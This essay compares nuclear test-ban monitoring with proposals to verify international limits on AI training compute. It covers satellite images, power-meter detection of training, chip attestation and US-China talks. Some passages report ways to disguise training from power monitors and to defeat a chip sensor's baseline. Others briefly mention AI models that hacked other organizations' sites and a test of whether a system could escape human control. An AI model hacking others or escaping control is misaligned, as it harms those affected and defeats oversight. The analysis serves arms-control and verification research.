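The legal bar on inspections before the treaty enters into force is the only one of these explanations that applies equally to all nine holdouts and every state that has ratified. It also explains the 2001 American funding decision better than a dislike of inspectors does, but it cannot explain why governments agreed to host sensors.

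Of the nine states that have not ratified the treaty, six have signed it, and five of those six have at least one certified monitoring facility. The three that have not signed have none. Signing probably did not cause this by itself, since a government willing to sign is also more likely to accept a station. Still, all five had accepted the aim of a complete test ban, at least in principle, before the Commission certified any facility on their territory. Nine cases are too few to prove a general rule, but they offer little evidence that a government that rejects the ban can be won over with sensors.

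### Why the ratifying states do not inspect one another

Many governments, including two with nuclear weapons, evidently accept on-site inspections. By July 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, which provides for such inspections (CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026)). Most of these states have no nuclear weapons sites to protect, so they risk little by accepting inspections. Ratification by Britain and France is stronger evidence, because both have weapons programs with secrets that inspectors might see. The European Union says that it and its members are among the largest funders of inspection technology (The Brussels Times).

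These states could in principle start without the holdouts. International law lets states apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the treaty allows it or they otherwise agree to. The members of a treaty limiting tanks and other conventional forces in Europe did this in 1992 and began inspecting one another several months before the treaty entered into force.

Austria proposed a clause for this, but the test ban treaty does not include it. Supporters of the treaty have since raised the idea again. The ratifying states would now have to make a separate agreement, and some would need their parliaments to approve it. They would also have to set up an Executive Council, or something like it, to vote on inspection requests.

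The holdouts could make it difficult for the ratifying states to conduct inspections among themselves. The Preparatory Commission has the trained staff and equipment, but it decides by consensus, so the United States, Russia or China could object to lending them out. The ratifying states could build their own inspection service, but they would have to pay for it. They also have reason not to antagonize the holdouts, which host many of the sensors and help fund the Commission. The United States is responsible for more than a fifth of its budget.

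Provisional application, even if it worked, would leave out the countries that others most suspect. Britain and France would be the only nuclear-armed states open to inspection. Nobody could use it to check American accusations against Russia and China, or Russia's similar accusations against the United States. Some governments may also fear that going ahead without the holdouts would make it easier for them to stay out permanently.

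Ajudeonu and colleagues recommend starting with the states that have not ratified instead. They suggest that China, Russia and the United States could tell one another the purpose and scope of their subcritical experiments and visit one another's test sites. The three governments could agree to this without ratifying the treaty, but any of them could also stop the visits at any time.

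## What remote monitoring of AI computing could observe

An AI counterpart of the test ban's sensor network would measure computing. Several proposed agreements would limit how much computing a developer may use to train one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals, two of which would set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Under any of these limits, monitors would have to find existing chips, track new ones and check what the chips are doing.

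Monitors would watch chips because data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, gives the same reason for monitoring compute. There are five main ways to monitor it.

| Channel | What it shows | What it misses | Whose cooperation it needs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
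| Satellite and thermal images | Location, growth and rough power of large sites | Small sites; the chips inside and their work | Nobody's | In use, though thermal images are little tried |
| Electricity data | How much power a site draws and, with fast meters, in what rhythm | The purpose of a steady load | The utility's or the operator's | Utilities have records; researchers have simulated fast meters |
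| Chip sales and inventories | How many chips exist and who bought them | Where they are and what they run | Chip makers' and, for a full count, the host's | Partial public estimates |
| Attestation by chips | What software and data a chip used | Chips outside the system | The host's | Some leading chips have the basic features |
| Monitored network links | What passes between chips | Links without a monitor | The host's | Still needs development |

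### Satellite images and sales records

Large AI data centers have outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. *Methodology*, by the research organization Epoch AI, explains how it estimates a data center's power from satellite images. Its analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the machines producing the heat. At a Google site in Omaha, they calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch thinks that 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with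 a range of 30 to 79 percent.

Images can also expose false claims. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that the foundations were still unfinished that month.

It is harder to tell from an image whether a finished site is running. Epoch AI could tell for one building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia because an August 2026 image showed traces of moving fans. Thermal images could help because they show which buildings and coolers give off heat, though the heat is the same whatever the chips are computing. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can pick out details as small as 3.5 meters.

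Small sites are the main gap in remote monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers use as a unit for comparing other chips. A site of about 1 megawatt needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

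Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print their circuits, so governments could track new chips from the factory. But a sales record identifies the buyer and may not show which building the chips are in. Counting Huawei's chips would require good intelligence or help from Huawei or the Chinese government.

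Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a data center of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state were actively hiding it, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

### What 100 megawatts can compute in 90 days

Suppose satellite images suggest that a data center draws 100 megawatts at full load. Cooling and other overheads take part of that. Epoch AI finds that a site's total power is typically about 1.3 times what its computing equipment needs, which leaves 77 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one kilowatt for an H100 and its share of the server, and Epoch adds 14 percent for other equipment, such as networking:

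Chips = 100,000 kW ÷ (1.3 × 1.14 × 1 kW) ≈ 67,000

The Colossus data center in Memphis has 200,000 chips and a planned supply of 300 megawatts, which also comes to about 67,000 chips per 100 megawatts.

Epoch gives an H100's top speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 8-bit arithmetic common in large training runs. Chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so we can assume they reach half of that, as Scher and colleagues do in their cost estimates. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds:

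67,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At that rate, the site would pass a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four hours. It could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in 17 hours, but it would need almost six months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

The answer depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's 170 megawatts of computing equipment, which uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, is equivalent to 81,000 H100s. At the same efficiency, the 100-megawatt site would perform only about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

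The newest chips do more computing per megawatt than the H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Computing per megawatt at the largest sites has therefore grown by roughly 40 percent a year. If that trend applies to the example, a site with the best chips of 2026 could do about 10²⁷ FLOP, almost four times as much as one like Horinger. An observer who knows only a site's power has to allow for this whole range.

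The same arithmetic gives a rough detection threshold for satellites. The smallest site that satellites reliably find has about 10,000 H100s, which could do 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A developer would need about 130,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, but only about 130 to reach 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore help a lot in verifying a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, at least against a developer who trains at one site, but very little in verifying a limit of 10²⁴.

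### Training and serving users look alike on an electricity bill

A 100-megawatt data center might be training a new model or using an existing one to answer questions from the public (inference). *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the demands on power systems, describes the absolute power needs of training and inference as comparable. Even a very large site may be intended for inference. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users and has no plans to train models on them.

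Training brings machines somewhat closer to their power limit than inference does. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study that found about 3 percent of power capacity was spare during training and 21 percent during inference. But a site drawing 79 percent of its maximum could be serving users at full load or training on about four-fifths of its chips, and utility records cannot distinguish the two. The records are better for finding unexplained loads, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power day and night.

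A faster power meter might distinguish training from serving users. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that these swings reached tens of megawatts when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Requests from users arrive irregularly, so they don't produce this rhythm.

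Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data center's main supply that took at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute observation. That would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Over a full day, the method could detect at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise they found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, that disguise required roughly two to more than three times as much computing to get the same result.

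These results come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real data center with many chips. The method detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle could set it off, and it might miss training that does not keep all the chips in step.

Sensors can also go on individual chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test with a sensor clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The system first recorded the current the chip drew during declared work, then flagged readings that differed. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 67,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 7,600 false alarms an hour, so monitors would have to combine the readings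 or check only a sample.

The sensor works outside the chip, but someone has to install it inside the data center. Monitors also need access to the operator's hardware to record the declared work. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the system could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

### Reports from chips and network links

An operator could instead provide reports generated by the chips themselves. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data secret during a calculation and lets the chip produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed report of what it ran. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) explains how two rival states could use this.

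As a chip works, it would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that tie the operator to specific code and data without revealing them. The operator would later send the code and data to a neutral data center that both states had built and checked. Computers there would confirm that these matched the commitments and test whether the work had followed the rules. The other state would learn only the result of these checks.

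The second design uses devices on the network cables to make commitments about all the traffic between machines. These devices can be less advanced than an AI chip, so both states could examine them more easily or make them together. Harack and colleagues think states might design and install them in as little as several months. Adding new monitoring features to the chips themselves would take years, and it would be very hard to prove that the features had no secret second purpose, partly because examining the full structure of a finished chip destroys it.

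Network limits could also make large training runs difficult without stopping inference. Chips that train a model together must constantly share results, while chips that serve different users can work separately. Monitors could allow only slow links between small groups of chips. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that these limits may stop working as developers learn to train over slower connections.

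Neither design reveals anything about computers outside it. Attestations could show that every declared chip had followed the rules even while a hidden data center was breaking them.

### What crosses a border

The seismic waves from an underground nuclear test cross borders, and the tester can weaken them but not eliminate them. Training a model produces no comparable signal. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does any other work on the same chips. The code, the data and the messages between chips could show what kind of work the chips are doing, but these stay inside the building unless the operator releases them or a spy obtains them.

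Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on AI computing from outside alone. General-purpose hardware can do many kinds of work, so its size and type do not show what it was used for. Intelligence might fill some gaps, but a government may be unwilling to show its evidence, as the United States may have been over Lop Nor. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expects that even checking monitoring features on AI chips would require inspections.

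Hosting is also different. A seismic station mainly monitors countries other than its host, whereas a meter on a data center's power cable monitors only that data center. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same chips may do commercial, intelligence and military work. The readings could therefore help a rival to spy.

A large training run can last for weeks or months, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is over in an instant, so monitors who notice a run early could object before the model is finished. But afterward they would have less to look for, because a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy and move, while a nuclear test can leave traces at a fixed place. Daley argues that a system that discovers a run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

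### Why a fixed limit loses its meaning

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model as algorithms and data improve, whereas a one-kiloton explosion releases as much energy today as it did in 1958. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their proposed limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to monitor remotely than a data center.

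Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same capabilities. If a model needed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today and that requirement halved every year, an equally capable one would need only 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. More developers could then afford to develop one, and they could use smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as this happens, the search for hidden data centers will fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known sites.

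Developers can also improve a model's results without a new training run. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer before answering, and Daley notes that this extra computing can add new capabilities. A monitor that looked only for training would miss the change, because the extra computing is all inference. An agreement to limit what AI can do might therefore have to cover the amount of computing used to run models as well as to train them.

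### What is possible under pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues wanted conclusions that would hold despite developments like these, so they assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centers without losing much efficiency, and that algorithms might improve quickly. They also assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work in detail.

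On these assumptions, they judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centers, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, expecting only limited verification even after five years of work. States could already verify some simpler arrangements, such as pooling resources for a shared project.

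The finding about data centers is encouraging, but it is based on a review of existing research and discussions among specialists, not a trial. The design that uses existing chips depends on security features that would have to withstand extremely sophisticated attacks, and the authors list this as a subject for further research. They also say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of the network design. Both designs require the two states to build a neutral data center that neither can secretly control.

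### Where people still have to go in

Both designs also assume that inspectors have checked the hardware and that somebody keeps watching it for tampering. The table shows how far remote evidence could help verify several claims a government might make.

| Claim | Remote evidence | What someone must check on site |
|---|---|---|
| This site uses about 100 megawatts | Satellite images | Nothing, if a rough figure is enough |
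| We have declared every chip in the building | Sales records | The actual inventory |
| This site is not training a large model | A fast power meter | That the meter covers the whole supply and works properly |
| These chips ran only permitted work | Attestations | That the chips are genuine and nobody has tampered with them |
| All network traffic passes through the monitors | Signed records from the devices | That there are no other connections |
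| We have no secret data centers | Images, sales records and intelligence | Any suspicious site |

Harack and colleagues think inspectors would learn few secrets by walking through a data center. They would see the layout, the equipment and the cables, which they would be there to examine. The larger problem is that millions of chips are already in use, too many for inspectors to examine all of them often. Inspectors could check a whole site once, seal or monitor it, and return to check small parts, for example after the operator had replaced equipment.

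Engineers who service the test ban's monitoring stations rarely enter a place where anyone suspects a nuclear test. But the more informative sensors for monitoring AI computing would have to be inside the suspected data center or on its power supply, so installing and maintaining them would require some of the access that the test ban reserves for on-site inspections.

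## Could AI monitoring begin before binding limits?

A government is unlikely to let a rival attach meters and network monitors to its data centers while both are free to train any model they like. A voluntary scheme would have to start with information each side could hand over without letting anyone into its data centers.

### A minimal scheme

Suppose the United States and China agreed to report every month on each of their computing sites above 10 megawatts, about the smallest that satellites reliably find. A technical body with staff from both countries would compare the reports with satellite images and chip sales, ask about discrepancies and give both governments the same files. The agreement would not limit training, and inspections would wait for a later treaty.

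The example borrows from published proposals. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, suggests that rivals share the locations of their major data centers and updates on what their internal models can do. Daley describes a jointly governed technical secretariat, but for a stronger agreement that would require states to declare large training runs in advance and ban undeclared ones.

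| Item in the report | How the other side could check it | What else it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Satellite images | Little, if satellites can already see the site |
| Maximum power | Images of cooling equipment | How much computing the country could mobilize in a crisis |
| Number and type of chips | Sales records, in part | Shortages and dependence on particular suppliers |
| Average power use | Perhaps thermal images, roughly | When the site is busy or out of order |
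| Planned expansion | Images of construction, once it starts | A company's investment plans |

The reports would have to come at least monthly to be useful as a warning. Based on the calculation for a 100-megawatt site, a 300-megawatt site full of H100 chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the higher of the proposed limits, in about 58 days. A developer could start and finish such a run between quarterly reports. Even monthly reports would show only how much the other side could train, not what it was training.

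### The case for starting small

According to Baker, all the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Checks against the spread of nuclear weapons first covered only research reactors and later all of a state's nuclear facilities. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system for AI, with powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. With such a system, governments could find out while the stakes were low whether the costs and the loss of secrecy were tolerable.

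Although strong systems had weak predecessors, weak systems may not usually become strong. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, partly because governments disagreed about commercial secrets, biodefense and export controls. The early nuclear systems Baker describes also checked compliance with agreed rules, whereas the scheme described here would have no rules to check.

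The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, in the brief that CADE summarizes, also favors tracking compute first and adding monitoring features to the hardware later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a plan to phase in its draft agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. But Scher and colleagues expect little trust between the parties, so the full agreement would rely on strong verification, including challenge inspections to find hidden chips. A voluntary exchange of data could be at most an early step toward that.

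A study of past treaties gives mixed support to the idea of a joint technical body. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control research center at Uppsala University, that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that international organizations, whether created by the treaty or already in existence, used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

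But in 95 percent of the bilateral cases, the parties did the inspecting themselves instead of using such an organization. For example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A joint US-Chinese body would be unusual, and it would have no third country to settle disagreements among its staff.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the "primary layer" of a future AI treaty, with on-site inspections as a backstop. By "primary" they mean that verification would rely mostly on monitoring, not that monitoring would start years before the treaty. They also found that only bilateral treaties contained promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites or hide things from them. The United States and China could add similar promises to a voluntary scheme, which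 would protect the main means of checking the reports without requiring access to any site.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2026, the United States and China decided to resume official talks on AI safety after a break of about two years. China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the May summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that worries about access, verification and relative advantage could easily derail the talks. The United States had issued no parallel statement by the time the paper appeared.

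On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two sides held their first AI dialogue that month while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*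 (2026).

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

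Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's official account had one line on AI, which called for better coordination and for keeping the technology "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of the announced results includes data about computing sites.

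The incident channel is much more limited than the scheme described above, because a government would use it only after something had gone wrong and would decide for itself what to report. But it could lead to regular technical contact. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes phasing in a coordinating group that has technical subgroups and includes people from industry. One subgroup could take on an exchange of computing data.

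### Which of the nuclear network's advantages exist for AI

Several conditions made it easier for governments to accept the test ban's sensors. Few of them exist for AI.

| Condition | Nuclear test monitoring | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint already practiced | The five recognized nuclear powers had stopped testing by late 1996 | Only short pauses by individual companies |
| Long joint trials | Scientists from East and West ran three | The two governments have announced none |
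| Equal access to data | Every signatory can get all the data | Easy to promise, but the same data may be worth more to one side |
| Benefits to hosts | Equipment, training and tsunami warnings | Mainly information about the other side |
| A written treaty | Signed in 1996, with a list of stations | Only drafts by researchers |

#### Restraint

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked other organizations' sites. Both companies paused training on new models, but largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Also in July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 people had signed by September, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to the Center for American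 Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter did not specify how pacing would work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* interprets the letter as a request for verification tools, which would let the US and China slow down without trusting each other.

On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A way to check what China was doing would answer part of this objection, so the lack of restraint is also a reason to monitor.

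Some Chinese developers have been more careful about what they release. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model and that Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed. But data on power use and chips could not reveal this kind of restraint, because a company can train a dangerous model and then decide not to release it.

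The early seismic trials did not require countries to stop testing nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data in 1984 while both were still testing. Those trials are a closer precedent for a voluntary AI scheme than the permanent network is. But under an AI scheme, each country would report on its own AI industry while trying to expand it faster than its rival's.

#### Joint trials

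Daley wants joint testing to begin before governments' treaty positions harden, and cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that this can work. AI moves too fast for another twenty-year program, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would test what each monitoring system could detect, what secrets it would leak and how quickly it would give warning. They would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to simulate, and other teams would repeat the tests. Opponents would then find it harder to raise a new technical dispute whenever an agreement was close.

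Some groundwork exists. On 24 November a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the two countries could verify AI commitments and develop the tools in a way both would trust. They say that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Chinese state media have also raised the idea of "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. That would mean testing models rather than monitoring equipment, but it would give technical staff from both countries practice in working together.

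The United States may gain monitoring experience on its own by enforcing its limits on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be ready in about a year. These would check whether chips stay in authorized places, whether buyers are legitimate and whether anyone uses the chips for prohibited purposes. The same methods could later help monitor an international agreement. But China is a main target of the export limits, so it would probably not see these checks as a neutral trial.

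Testing monitoring tools now could also make a later treaty less disruptive. In the review *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes that tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would probably require shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the data centers could stay open for permitted uses.

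#### Equal access and reciprocity

A joint body could give both governments identical files, but the files might be more useful to the United States. Counting Huawei's chips from outside is difficult, whereas many large American sites already appear in company announcements and public databases. China might therefore want something else in return.

Before the September talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster set out two conditions: the United States should distinguish real security threats from ordinary competition, and it should first show that any rules bind its own companies. The second condition is awkward because the American framework for testing frontier models, which an executive order of 2 June called voluntary, is secret. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has largely met the condition anyway, since it has restricted releases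 by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight models. But China cannot easily check this without seeing the framework, and publishing it would be a much smaller concession than opening a data center to inspectors.

#### Benefits to hosts

A list of data centers has no obvious civil use comparable to a tsunami warning. China would probably most want easier access to advanced chips in return, but Bessent's September proposal left out export controls. The United States tightened chip export limits just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

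*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that governments should keep safety talks separate from economic competition, so that neither side uses catastrophic risks as a bargaining chip. But negotiators would then have little to offer a reluctant participant except information.

Companies would also need a reason to participate, since they run many of the sites and would have to supply the chip counts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit monitoring before technology does. Companies are already disclosing more about their models, although Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021 in which only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent recently published an 81-page report that included outside evaluations, and DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of whether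 one of its systems could escape human control. Such reports can reassure customers, but a company gains little by telling a foreign government how many chips it has.

#### A treaty to prepare for

The Preparatory Commission knows what rule it is preparing to verify, but a US-Chinese technical body would not. For example, reports on sites above 10 megawatts would be useful for verifying a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but of very little use for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

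The scientists who designed the seismic network also worked for many years without a treaty text, so the lack of one for AI does not rule out monitoring trials. But spending heavily on permanent equipment would be risky, because it might not suit the limit eventually adopted.

### What the reports could give away

Daley summarizes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's general explanation for why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to see whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the monitoring state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough to check compliance without being too dangerous for the state being monitored. This is hardest when satellites and other national means are not enough and the same building houses both permitted and banned work.

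Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and looks different from civilian buildings, so satellites can count silos without revealing much else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits to find out may see valuable industrial processes. Daley puts AI computing between the two, because the buildings are easy to find, but the same chips can be used for both permitted and secret work.

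Better analysis does not necessarily solve this problem. Daley argues that AI tools able to detect a banned training run could also extract more from harmless-looking data. Monthly power figures might show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and outage records might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what a rival with better tools could learn from the stored data years later.

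Daley expects fear of spying to grow in a cycle. A government that fears spying shares less, which leaves its rival less certain. Politicians who dislike the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, and the demand for more access increases the fear. Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", which means designing each channel to transmit the agreed fact and as little else as possible, and letting the monitored side check what the other collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole system against a hostile government.

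Baker is more optimistic. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so Baker reasons that disclosing the location of a data center should be manageable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival, but satellites can already find the large ones.

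Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar argument for publishing general technical figures, such as how computing and data relate to a model's abilities. Leading companies in both countries probably know these already, so publishing them should not change the balance between the two countries. The argument does not apply to the number of chips at a particular site or how heavily its owner uses them. Outsiders would learn the most from these site figures, but the figures are also the hardest to check and the most useful to a spy.

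#### Whether the leader wants to give warning

A warning system suits two rivals who both expect the race to continue. Each gives up the chance to surprise the other, but no longer has to prepare as urgently for being surprised. But a government that thinks a lead in AI could become permanent has reason to hide its progress. Daley notes that the trailing country might then welcome monitoring, while the leader would have no incentive to join.

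Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. His position would probably make the United States harder to persuade than China. China fears that safety talks are another attempt to contain its technology, as an account linked to its state broadcaster said in September. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, warned that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments brought their policies closer to their stated aims.

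### If the voluntary scheme becomes permanent

An AI monitoring scheme could end up like the test ban's sensors, which have run for more than twenty years without the treaty in force. Both governments would get some information and could point to the scheme whenever people demanded action, and they might feel less pressure to accept a limit. The technical body would depend on both governments to keep it going, so its staff might avoid awkward questions.

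The partial test ban of 1963 is an older warning, since governments took another 33 years to agree on a full one.

It is hard to show that partial measures caused these delays. The states that have not ratified the test ban mostly give reasons unrelated to the sensors, and without a working network, American senators would have had a stronger argument that other countries could cheat. The test ban is therefore poor evidence that monitoring either delays binding rules or brings them closer.

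Baker's history suggests that governments often strengthen a weak system after it fails. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the checks. The hacking incidents of July 2026 helped lead to the talks on an incident channel, but no limits on AI development followed. Waiting for a worse failure would be dangerous, particularly if it involved a model people could no longer control.

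Voluntary arrangements can also become stricter. The Center for American Progress calls the American testing framework a de facto licensing system, because the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to limit a release. But nobody has the kind of power over the United States and China that a government has over its own companies.

International organizations have the same difficulty with powerful states. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, notes that Russia used its position on the UN Security Council to protect Syria from stricter penalties for violating the chemical weapons ban. Wasil also notes that the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. The agreement survived in a weakened form because other countries still supported it. A voluntary scheme with two members would end if either left.

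#### Whether information is enough

Supporters can reply that the information would be worth having even if no limits followed. *The Closing Window* argues that it would help governments judge whether a rival was approaching catastrophically dangerous AI, and so decide when both should stop. Thorbecke wants each side to know enough about the other's fears, and what it is doing about them, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) makes a similar case for cooperation that requires neither trust nor a slowdown.

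This reply is reasonable, but reports that cover only what satellites already show would add little. Information can also make a race worse, because a government that learned its rival had twice as many chips as expected might build faster. Reports on computing would reduce suspicion only if the truth was less alarming than what each side had assumed.

The two governments could agree that the scheme would end after, say, three years unless they had opened talks on limits. The threat to end it might not be very credible, because both would lose the data, and extending the scheme would be easier than negotiating a treaty.

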